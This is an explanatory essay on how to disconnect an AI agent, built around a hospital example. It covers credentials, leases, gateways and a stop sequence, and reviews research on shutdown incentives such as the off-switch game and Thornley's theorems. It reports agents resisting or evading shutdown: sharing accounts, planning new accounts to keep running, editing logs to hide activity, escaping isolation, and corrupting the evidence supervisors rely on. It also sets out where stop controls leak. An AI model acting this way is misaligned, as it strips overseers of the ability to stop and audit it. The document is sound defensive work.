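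The hospital can run a large number of tests. If a stop failed once in 100 attempts on average, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be just under 5%. A clean run of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Software tests are easy to repeat, because engineers can run them overnight on a copy of the system. But the evidence only covers the conditions tested, and a copy won't have a full emergency department connected to it. The hospital would still need to test the real system occasionally, at a quiet time and with staff ready to take over.

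### What procedures do better

An automatic stop responds only to what its designers decided to measure. Suppose the hospital's agent starts sending families accurate, polite messages about diagnoses doctors have not yet discussed with the patients. The number of messages is normal, every drug dose is right, and the agent is using its own account. A monitor that counts orders would not react, but a nurse who saw one of the messages would know immediately that something was wrong.

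People at La Porte also found hazards that the equipment had not shown them. Emergency responders went into the building and discovered the open drain valves, which one of them later closed by hand. An operator sent to fetch breathing apparatus began to feel ill outdoors. She could not smell gas, but guessed that she was in danger and went back inside. It is also hard to see how Hugging Face could have designed an automatic stop specifically for the escaped OpenAI agents that it stopped in July 2026.

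Procedures are also much easier to change. When the hospital gives its agent a new tool, a manager can revise the instructions the same afternoon, while engineers may need weeks to extend and test the automatic stop.

These are good reasons to leave people in charge of recognising unexpected harm, but they do not justify making the disconnection itself depend on a long procedure. The nurse who notices the messages needs a way to stop them that is already built and tested. Automatic triggers can cover the few dangers the hospital can define in advance, such as far too many medication orders in a minute. For everything else, staff can judge when to use the same stop, with instructions short enough to fit on a card beside the button.

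## What has to be cut to disconnect an AI agent?

Staff can break the chain from the supplier's model to the pharmacy system in at least seven places, and the hospital has to choose which of these its stop button will cut. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a hospital that has prepared every cut in advance.

| Where to cut | What stops | What may keep running | Speed | Who controls it |
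|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running program | Every step on that server | Copies, sub-agents, scheduled jobs | Under a second | Hospital IT staff |
| Credentials | New logins to the agent's accounts | Existing tokens and open sessions | Seconds to an hour or more | Whoever runs the login system |
| Gateway for tool calls | Every tool request that passes through it | The program, the model and any route around the gateway | About a second | Hospital IT staff |
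| Outbound network access | Contact with outside services | The program and its access to systems inside the hospital | Seconds | Hospital network team |
| Link to the inference service | New output from the model | Steps the program has already received | Seconds | Hospital network team |
| Account with the supplier | All use of the model through that account, on any server | Steps the program has already received | Minutes online, longer by phone | Hospital and supplier |
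| Hardware | Everything on that machine | Other machines | Seconds | Whoever has the machine |

### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends making more than one of these cuts. It published interim advice on AI agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and is working on formal guidance to replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the AI process may not be enough, so organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

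The advice followed worrying results from tests by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. In July, researchers found 19 instances across 10 evaluation runs in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) adds that agents shared accounts with one another, considered creating new accounts so they could continue, and edited their earlier activity to look harmless after someone raised the alarm.

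The institute had disabled the models' usual protections against misuse and not restricted the agents' internet access, so a well-configured agent in a hospital should be less dangerous. But the results are still useful for planning a shutdown, because revoking one agent's account achieves little if the agent can use another's, and a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence.

The NCSC also advises organisations to monitor agents much as they monitor human users. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says that nobody budgets for this, and that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

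Some tasks may not need an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC wrote with agencies from four other countries, tells organisations to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value.

### The program and everything it has started

Killing the agent's program is the quickest way to disconnect the agent, but the program may restart. Many servers run a service manager, software that restarts important programs when they crash. If a technician kills the program with SIGKILL, the service manager may treat this as a crash and start the program again within a second. The technician therefore has to configure the service manager to leave the program off, including after a reboot. On a group of servers that share work, similar software may start a replacement on another machine.

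Scheduled jobs can also run after the agent's main program has stopped. Suppose the server's scheduler starts a small program at six every morning that asks the model for a list of likely discharges and books beds accordingly. The messaging system might also hold a message that the agent wrote at midnight and scheduled for seven. A technician who checks the server's running programs at two in the morning will find neither. The hospital needs a list of every place where the agent can schedule something, and someone has to suspend the agent's entries in each.

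The agent may also have started sub-agents, which are other agents that do parts of its task. Killing a program does not normally kill the programs it has started so, for example, four sub-agents writing discharge letters would keep writing after the agent was killed. The hospital's technician cannot kill any sub-agents that run on another company's servers.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access its systems and have stopped all activity. The article argues that the drill has to cover agents working as a team, citing OpenAI's tests of July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part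 in the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping those 700 one at a time, at ten seconds each, would have taken an operator nearly two hours.

A better arrangement is to make each sub-agent's permission depend on the permission of the agent that started it, so that cancelling the main agent's permission also cancels those of its sub-agents. This works only for sub-agents registered in the hospital's systems. If the main agent can start others through an outside service without registering them, the hospital has to rely on cutting the main agent's credentials and network access.

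### Credentials and the delay in revoking them

Revoking the agent's credentials works wherever the program is running, so it also cuts off copies, restarted programs and any sub-agents that use the same credentials. But revocation can take effect long after somebody orders it.

The delay comes from the way many login systems work. The agent's program first proves its identity to an authorization server, which issues a token, a piece of data that specifies what the program may do and when the permission expires. The program then sends the token with every request. In a common design, the receiving system checks the token's digital signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, and it lets the pharmacy system keep working when the authorization server is down, but the pharmacy system will also accept a cancelled token until it expires.

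Okta, a company that sells software for managing logins, describes a "kill switch" in its documentation for Okta for AI Agents. An administrator operates it manually by disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well.

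Suppose each token lasts 60 minutes and the agent makes two calls a second. If the agent obtained a token just before the administrator finished, it can make up to 7,200 calls after the order to stop. If the order comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 3,600. Tokens that last five minutes would reduce the maximum to 600, but the program would have to request them twelve times as often. The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime.

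Explicit revocation is faster, but only if it reaches the receiving system. The pharmacy system could check the token with the authorization server on every request from the agent. If it instead caches each result for five minutes to save time, revocation could take five minutes to work. Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens. If the agent opened a database connection at midnight, that connection may still work after an administrator cancels the password at two, so the administrator has to close the connection separately.

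An agent may also hold more credentials than anyone remembers giving it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC counts the following as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning the range of things it could damage:

- API keys, which are long passwords that programs use to access a service.
- OAuth grants, which let software use a person's account without knowing the password.
- SSH keys, which let a person or program log in to a server.
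- Authenticated sessions, which are connections that have already passed a login check.

An agent may not have its own account. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, AI coding agents, for example, run commands with the user's permissions. If a doctor had lent the hospital's agent her login, revoking it would lock her out too, perhaps in the middle of a shift. The records system would also list the agent's orders under her name, making them hard to distinguish from her own. An OAuth grant is better, because the hospital can revoke it without affecting the doctor's login. It is better still to give each agent a unique identity with only the permissions its task requires, as the NCSC recommends.

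If several agents share an authorization server, disabling it, as Okta's procedure requires, would also prevent the healthy agents from getting new tokens. They would all stop within about an hour unless someone switched the server back on.

### Leases

Revocation works only if the order to stop reaches every system that accepts the agent's credentials. With a lease, the agent's permission expires unless renewed, so a lost renewal message stops the agent.

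At the hospital, a renewal server could send the pharmacy system a message every ten seconds allowing the agent to continue for another 30 seconds. When the night supervisor presses the button, the renewals stop, and the agent's permission lapses within about 30 seconds. At two calls a second, the agent can make up to 60 more calls, compared with 7,200 under the 60-minute token. This limit applies even if a network fault keeps the stop message from reaching the pharmacy system.

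The hospital must enforce the lease through a system outside the agent's program, because a faulty program might ignore its own expiry time. The renewal server must also check for a stop order before each renewal. A short-lived token can serve as a lease if the authorization server makes this check. If the server issues a new token to any program that requests one, the agent can keep its access despite the token's short lifetime.

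The disadvantage of a lease is that every healthy agent halts if the renewal server fails. Suppose the server is down for four minutes twice a year. With 30-second leases, all of the hospital's agents would halt both times. With ten-minute leases, renewed every minute, none of them would, but an agent could make 1,200 calls in the ten minutes after an order to stop. The length of the lease is therefore roughly both the longest delay in stopping an agent and the longest server outage that healthy agents can work through.

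A second renewal server reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If either server can renew the lease, the stop order has to reach both. If both servers have to renew it, the failure of either one halts the agents.

The hospital could also give different tasks leases of different lengths. It might choose 30 seconds for medication orders and ten minutes for bed bookings, since a wrong booking is usually easier to correct than a wrong dose.

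### The gateway and the network

A tool gateway is a program that receives all of the agent's tool requests and either passes them on or refuses them. It is probably the best place to connect the hospital's stop button, because it can refuse the next request and staff can also use it for a partial stop. For example, the supervisor could block every request that changes a record while letting the agent read the bed list. The gateway cannot stop orders that the pharmacy system has already accepted.

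Closing the gateway also fails if the agent can bypass it. If the agent's program holds a pharmacy credential and its server can connect to the pharmacy system, the agent can send orders directly. Engineers can prevent this by having the gateway hold the credentials and add them to approved requests. The NCSC suggests a similar use of a proxy, a program that passes on network requests. This also solves most of the problem of token delay, because the agent's program never holds a token it could use after the gateway closes. As a second barrier, the network can block any connection between the agent's server and the hospital's other systems that doesn't go through the gateway.

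Turner reports that the NCSC favours denying network access by default where possible and permitting only the connections an agent needs. If an agent needs wider internet access, a proxy can require a person to approve communications outside the agreed boundaries. The agency describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access, where the model runs locally. An agent at the strictest level is easier to stop because it has no outside connections to find and close in an emergency.

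Cutting outbound network access also blocks routes that nobody anticipated, such as a file-sharing site that the agent has started to use. But a rule that blocks traffic to the internet may not cover traffic inside the hospital, so the agent might still reach the pharmacy system. Many firewalls also let existing connections continue after a rule change, so the network team has to close the agent's open connections as well as block new ones.

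Commercial stops vary in how much they cut. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "session quarantine", which suspends one problematic task or queue without crashing the agent. Staff can resume the task once they fix the problem. This would suit a hospital with one bad batch of bed bookings, but would be too narrow if the fault affected everything the agent did. The article also describes circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when, for instance, it makes too many requests or spends too much on the model.

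Buyers also need to check which functions already exist. Okta's kill switch does not respond automatically to policy violations or unusual behaviour. According to an undated Okta support page, automatic triggers are planned but not in any current release. For now, customers who need a near-real-time response have to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for stopping an agent by hand.

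### The model and its supplier

After staff block the link to the inference service, the program may still carry out the last output it received. If the model requests one tool call at a time, that may be only one call. If the last output was a script that files 400 medication orders, the program may file all 400.

Some programs are also set to switch to another supplier's model when the usual one does not respond. This is sensible in an outage, but during a stop it gives the agent a new source of instructions, so the block has to cover every model the program can reach.

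Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organisations to keep the agent's program, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service separate where possible. Separation gives staff a definite link to cut. If the model and the program run on the same computer, a network block will not separate them, and staff may have to stop the whole machine.

The hospital can also cancel the API key that its programs use to access the supplier's model. This cuts off every program that uses the key, including a forgotten copy of the agent on a contractor's laptop, outside the control of the hospital's firewall. If the hospital uses the same key to transcribe clinic letters, transcription will stop too, so each agent should have its own key. The hospital should find out in advance how long a cancelled key keeps working and whether the supplier completes requests already in progress.

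The supplier can also close the account, with or without the hospital's agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers for a reason unrelated to anything a particular customer's agent had done.

### Hardware

Someone at the hospital could unplug the agent's server, but this would also stop unrelated programs on that machine and erase any evidence held only in its memory. The agent's program may also start again when the power returns. The chips that run the model are usually in a data centre that serves many customers, and shutting it down would be far out of proportion to one hospital's wrong doses.

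Researchers have proposed building off-switches into AI chips, mainly to prevent people from using stolen or diverted ones. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) suggested using security features that some chips already have. A chip would work only if it had an unused licence from a regulator. Someone with physical access to the chip could still attack this design.

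A later proposal, by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is to build thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip:

1. Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
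4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each authorised operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing some essential job, such as routing data through the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

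This proposed design is a lease built into hardware. Petrie chose it because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place and disconnected from the internet. Chips that lose contact with the authoriser eventually halt, which is the usual weakness of a lease, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days to leave time to restore communication. That may be short enough to stop someone from training a dangerous model on stolen chips, but it would be too slow for the hospital's agent, which could make 172,800 calls in a single day.

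### A stop sequence for the hospital

After a stop, the hospital needs to know what the agent did, so staff can correct its orders and engineers can find the fault. But collecting evidence before the stop would give the agent more time to do harm, and killing the program first would destroy whatever was only in its memory. The simplest solution is to copy the logs continuously to a separate server.

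Turner reports that the NCSC recommends recording agents' transcripts, access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. The agency also advises making these logs immutable where possible, so that investigators can trust them. The agent should not have a credential that can change or delete them.

If the hospital has such a log server, a 30-second lease and a gateway that holds the agent's credentials, the stop could go as follows:

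1. The night supervisor presses the button. The gateway immediately refuses all of the agent's requests, the renewal server stops renewing its lease, and the firewall cuts its server off from everything except the log server and the technicians' own connection. This includes the link to the model. If the gateway fails to respond, the lease stops the agent's requests within about 30 seconds.
2. A technician tells the service manager not to restart the program, then freezes the program with SIGSTOP.
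3. The technician suspends the agent's scheduled jobs and stops its sub-agents, contacting any outside companies that run them.
4. An administrator revokes the agent's tokens, keys and grants, closes its open sessions, and cancels its API key with the supplier. The administrator also looks for accounts that the agent may have created or borrowed.
5. The technician copies the program's memory and files to secure storage, then kills the program. Someone asks the supplier to preserve its records of the hospital's requests, because it might otherwise delete them on a regular schedule.
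6. Staff try the agent's old credentials from a test computer and confirm that every system refuses them. They then watch the pharmacy, records and messaging systems' own logs for new activity, for at least as long as the agent's longest-lasting token. With 60-minute tokens, this means at least an hour.

Revoking the credentials can wait until the fourth step only because the agent's program doesn't hold them. If the program does hold them, the button should also start the revocation. If the program keeps making harmful requests after the first step, the technician should kill it immediately, even though its memory will be lost.

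The hospital should practise the sequence with the agent's sub-agents running and with each of the automatic cuts disabled in turn, to check whether the remaining cuts are enough. It should hold the first drills during the day. The NCSC similarly suggests that organisations may want to run agents only during office hours at first, and extend to nights and weekends once they have shown that their controls work.

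The supervisor has to carry out only the first step and can then turn to the medication orders still waiting in the pharmacy's queue.

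## Could the system interfere with its own shutdown?

The hospital's stop sequence relies on the agent not interfering. Unlike a lathe, an AI agent can react to a coming shutdown, because its output depends on what it has read, and that may include notice of the shutdown. If one of its tools can affect the shutdown, it could request that tool next.

Most research on this problem is mathematical and concerns idealised agents that pick whichever action scores best against a goal. Such an agent "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that the outcome scores higher.

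### Why staying on helps with most goals

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the basic concern: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot designed to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so any action that keeps it running scores well, even if the robot has no survival instinct. The same applies to systems that book beds or prove theorems. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different goals lead to the same subgoals.

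In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument needs more premises. An agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting what people ask for, may outweigh the benefit of staying on. He also doubts arguments based on the claim that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from what happens under most rearrangements of its values. Most possible drug combinations would harm a patient, but pharmacists don't choose them at random, and developers don't choose goals at random either.

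This is a fair objection to the claim that agents will probably resist. It still leaves developers with the job of putting in something that outweighs the incentive, and getting it right. As for actual systems, researchers have produced interference in contrived tests, but Perez finds it much rarer in realistic, benign ones, and Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, report that agents doing ordinary programming tasks failed to comply with a verifiable stop request in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. (Failing to comply may just mean carrying on with the work, whereas interference means acting on the stop itself.)

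### The off-switch game

One way to remove the incentive to resist shutdown is to make the agent unsure whether its plans are good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that aims to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

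Suppose the hospital's agent has a plan to move several patients overnight to free up beds. The plan is worth +10 if the patients are fit to move and −20 if they aren't, and the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that they are fit. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a supervisor who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if the patients are fit, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

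A supervisor who errs one time in five, in either direction, blocks some good plans and allows some bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. The result changes if the agent is more confident:

| Option | Plan is good with probability 0.6 | Plan is good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without waiting | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
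| Defer to a perfect supervisor | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to one who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 7.4 |

In the last column, the agent does better by acting than by deferring to the fallible supervisor. Over 100 such plans, she would catch four of the five bad ones, saving 80 points, but she would also block 19 good ones, losing 190. With these payoffs, the agent has no incentive to defer to her once it is more than about 89% confident that a plan is good.

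Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. The human's choice gives the agent free information about the action's value. For less reliable humans, and an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive a formula:

incentive to defer = variance × sensitivity − size of expected value × chance of a correction

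The variance measures how uncertain the agent is about the action's value. Sensitivity is how sharply the human's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. A correction is a human decision that goes against the agent's best guess. The incentive to allow shutdown should disappear in some cases, for example when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

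Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value. The loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from. This is a reason against simply making the agent very uncertain.

The main weakness of the approach is that the incentive depends on the agent's own estimates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in how programmers specify the possible goals can remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command. The incentive is weakest when the agent is confidently wrong, which is when the hospital most needs it to stop. For example, if the hospital's agent has an outdated drug table, it may be 95% confident in a wrong dose and treat the supervisor's objection as one of her mistakes.

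Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not defer to humans if it doesn't value learning or isn't certain that deferring will reveal what people actually prefer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation, as is normal on a night shift. If the agent has a laboratory result that the supervisor hasn't seen, even a sensible supervisor will sometimes block a good order.

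### Agents that learn from interruptions

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what happens when people repeatedly interrupt a system that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn more reward. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid them, and if they increase its reward, it may learn to seek them. A safely interruptible system does neither, and learns what it would have learned without the interruptions.

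Whether a system learns to avoid being interrupted depends on how it values its actions. For example, suppose an agent can send patients through ward A or ward B. Ward A leads to a reward of 10, but half the time a supervisor steps in and makes the agent do something else, which earns nothing. Ward B always leads to 7. An agent trained with Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a choice by what it actually did next, so it learns that ward A is worth 5 on average and comes to favour ward B. In effect, it has learned to avoid the supervisor. An agent trained with Q-learning, another standard method, values a choice by the best action available next, even if the supervisor prevented that action, so it still values ward A at 10.

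Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the proof requires that the system explore sufficiently and that people not interrupt it all the time while it learns, although the probability of an interruption can rise towards certainty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

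For the hospital, the bigger limitation is that the result is only about learning. It assumes that the interruption works, and shows only that the interruption need not distort what the system learns. An agent built on a model that has finished training may learn nothing from being stopped, but it could still make a plan that takes a coming shutdown into account after reading a message that mentions it.

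### Thornley's theorems

According to *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), a designer would want an agent to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem difficult, because an agent that never does anything would satisfy the others.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose the probability of a press is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it makes a press less likely, and 90% if it makes one more likely. Suppose also that the agent values carrying on at 10 and stopping at 2. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 9.2 for making a press less likely and 2.8 for making one more likely. The agent therefore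 tries to prevent the press. If it valued stopping at 10 and carrying on at 2, it would try to bring the press about, and the hospital would have a false stop.

The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. As Thorstad sets it out, it follows from six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
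- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- Moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, and only the results matter.

Thornley's three theorems suggest that such agents will often try to manipulate the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more. This is awkward for developers, because patience is useful in an agent that plans a week of bed bookings.

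The first five assumptions can all be disputed, but they describe something that looks a lot like ordinary competence. Thorstad's main objection is that asking an agent to stop can change its beliefs and preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs because people who ask for a shutdown have probably noticed something wrong. It can also change the preferences of an agent that cares about people's wishes. Such an agent may not mind tampering with a shutdown button in general but object to doing so after someone has asked it to stop, which breaks the sixth assumption.

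This is a good reason not to read the theorems as a prediction about every agent. But the point about beliefs is essentially the same argument as the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness, which is that an agent that is sure of its doses has less reason to believe the supervisor. Thorstad's argument also concerns existential catastrophe, and an agent might well heed a desperate warning about the end of the world but discount a supervisor's doubts about a dose.

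One proposed remedy, which Cullen and colleagues have tested in small grid games, is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent has nothing to gain by running for longer. Thorstad objects that it may also achieve less. In a game that the agent can extend from two steps to five, it chooses each length about half the time, however much more it could achieve in five. This loss would probably be smaller at the hospital, where people decide how long the agent runs, but a hospital pharmacy is very different from a grid game.

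### A system whose main goal is to shut down

Conitzer explores the opposite approach, which others had proposed before him: give the system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that a system with capabilities dangerous enough to worry its developers could also escape it. A simple, fast shutdown button would sit just outside the inner sandbox. The system would do useful work unless it became able to reach the button, in which case it would switch itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

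For example, the developers could set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If the system gained unrestricted access to the web, its best move would be to visit that page.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system, provided that four things hold for every dangerous level of capability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
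2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Perez focuses on the fourth, which no engineer can guarantee. A company whose expensive new system keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, a possibility Conitzer himself raises.

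He also worries that a system might work for years without reaching the button, until people rely on it heavily, and then find a way to shut itself down. For a hospital, this would be an outage without warning. The valve also responds to capability, whereas the hospital's problem is harm. An outdated drug table makes the agent more dangerous but no more capable, so the valve would stay shut while the wrong orders went through.

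### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

A designer who instead gives the agent a large penalty for disobeying a stop can't be sure it will obey, because a task worth 2,000 points outweighs a penalty of 1,000. According to Perez, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that no ordinary scale of values can make disobedience always unacceptable. Obeying the stop has to rank above every other goal, however large the reward. Even this works only if the surrounding systems can cope with the agent stopping.

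All of these proposals try to give the agent the right incentives. The hospital can't inspect those incentives, but it can control what the agent can do. The model acts only through the program, so, as Perez points out, its resistance has no effect unless the program has a permission that affects the stop.

The off-switch game shows why limiting the agent's permissions helps. When the agent was 95% confident, its best option was to act without the supervisor's consent, which scored 8.5 points. If its permissions rule that out, it can only defer, for 7.4 points, or switch itself off, for 0, so it defers however confident it is. In Thornley's setting, if the agent cannot change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, a preference for staying on gives it no reason to choose one option over another.

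Carey argues for safety guarantees that depend on one small, verified module being correct, because the alternative is to trust an entire model of human preferences. A gateway rule that refuses every request after a stop is about as small as a module gets. To protect that rule, the hospital has to keep more than the monitor and the logs out of the agent's reach. The agent's credentials should not let it:

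- change the gateway or the firewall
- renew its own lease or issue credentials
- create accounts or change anyone's permissions
- start programs on servers that the stop does not cover
- edit the software that enforces any of these limits.

The hospital also has to check what each permission allows the agent to do indirectly. An agent that can't edit the gateway's rules might be able to edit the file from which the gateway loads them, or reset the password of an administrator who can. A tester can log in with the agent's credentials, attempt each forbidden change and confirm that the system refuses it. The hardest case is an agent that helps to run the hospital's servers, because it needs some of these permissions to do its job. The hospital would have to keep the shutdown mechanism on separate machines, under accounts the agent doesn't manage.

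A shutdown control that depends on the model obeying can also be too easy to trigger. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A control outside the agent can check who is giving the order before shutting the agent down.

An agent's cooperation can still make a shutdown more orderly, for example if the agent withdraws a half-written order before it stops. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also includes any sub-agents. The supervisor can ask the agent to stop, as long as the shutdown goes ahead whatever the agent replies.

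If the permissions are set up correctly and the software enforces them, the stop works regardless of the agent's goals, confidence or arguments. But OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment in July 2026, and the Triton attackers reached safety controllers that were supposed to be independent, so the hospital still needs the lease and the firewall as backups to the gateway.

Permissions also don't prevent the agent from influencing the supervisor. If it reports that every dose has been checked, she may decide not to press the button. Perez warns that a system can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. The supervisor, like the monitor, should rely on the pharmacy's own records and not on the agent's report.

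Stopping the agent also does not undo what other people and systems have already done with its output. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. By the time the supervisor presses the button, a nurse may have given one of the wrong doses, and another hospital may have sent a patient by ambulance to a bed the agent booked.

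## What damage can a shutdown do in a network?

Wrong orders that the agent sent before it stopped can still reach patients. The shutdown itself can also cause damage by leaving a job half done, removing a safeguard, or leaving neighbouring systems to work from old information. Chemical plants and railways had these problems long before AI agents existed, and some of their solutions apply to AI agents too.

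### One medication order

Perez points out that after a stop, an agent's pending actions continue and its completed changes remain. A medication order may be pending or already completed, depending on when the supervisor presses the button.

Suppose the agent orders an antibiotic for the surgical patient in bed 14. Its program writes the order into the records system and sends it to the pharmacy system, which adds it to a queue. A pharmacist approves it, a drug cabinet on the ward releases the antibiotic, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

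| Where the order is when the agent stops | What happens if nobody acts | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the records system only | The record lists a drug that never arrives | Cancel the order or send it on |
| In the pharmacy queue | A pharmacist may approve it | Hold it until a clinician has checked it |
| Approved, with the drug in the cabinet | A nurse may give it | Lock the drawer and phone the ward |
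| Completed | The drug takes effect | Monitor or treat the patient |

The number of orders in progress is roughly their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. If the agent files two orders a minute and each takes 15 minutes to reach a patient, about 30 are in progress when the agent stops. A faster shutdown button would not stop these orders. The pharmacy system could hold every order from the agent's account, but one of them might be an urgent antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, so pharmacists would have to check the urgent drugs first.

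The most awkward case is a drug order that the program sent just before a technician shut it down. The pharmacy system may have received the order, but the program was no longer running to receive the reply. The patient may get two doses if a doctor orders the drug again, or none if she doesn't.

A transaction log helps with part of this problem. A database can group several changes into one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. It logs the changes before making them permanent and adds a final entry once the transaction is complete. After a crash, it uses the log to restore completed transactions and undo the rest. Killing the agent's program therefore can't leave a patient half moved between two beds if the same database tracks both beds and the program made the move as one transaction. But the records and pharmacy systems have separate databases, so staff would have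 to compare the two to find orders that appear in only one.

Repeat-safe commands, which engineers call idempotent, let anyone who gets no reply send an order again without duplicating it. The program gives each order a unique number, and the pharmacy system ignores a second order with the same number. This protection fails if the doctor writes a fresh order by hand, since it will have a new number or none. The wording of a command matters too, because repeating "raise the dose by 5 mg" increases the dose again, while repeating "set the dose to 5 mg" leaves it unchanged.

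If an action is complete, staff may need a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets it. They usually have to start with the most recent action and work backwards. If the agent discharged one patient from bed 14 and then booked another into it, they should cancel the booking before they reverse the discharge, or the bed will have two patients. Compensation is often incomplete. No one can take back a drug that a patient has absorbed, and in Perez's example of an agent that sells off its owner's investments, unwinding the trades is slow and costly. Perez also cites a survey of agent security that found many deployed agents still lack transactional safeguards or a way to roll back their changes.

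Logs and repeat-safe commands exist mainly to help finish interrupted work. This is useful to a hospital after an outage, but may be dangerous after a system has been stopped for causing harm. If a restarted program completes eight unfinished medication orders, all eight doses may be wrong. The emergency stop should therefore mark unfinished orders as held, so that no recovery routine can release them before a clinician has reviewed them.

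### Why a chemical plant has to shut down in order

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly is dangerous because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. According to Perez, an abrupt stop can cause a runaway reaction, a build-up of pressure or a release of toxic or flammable gas.

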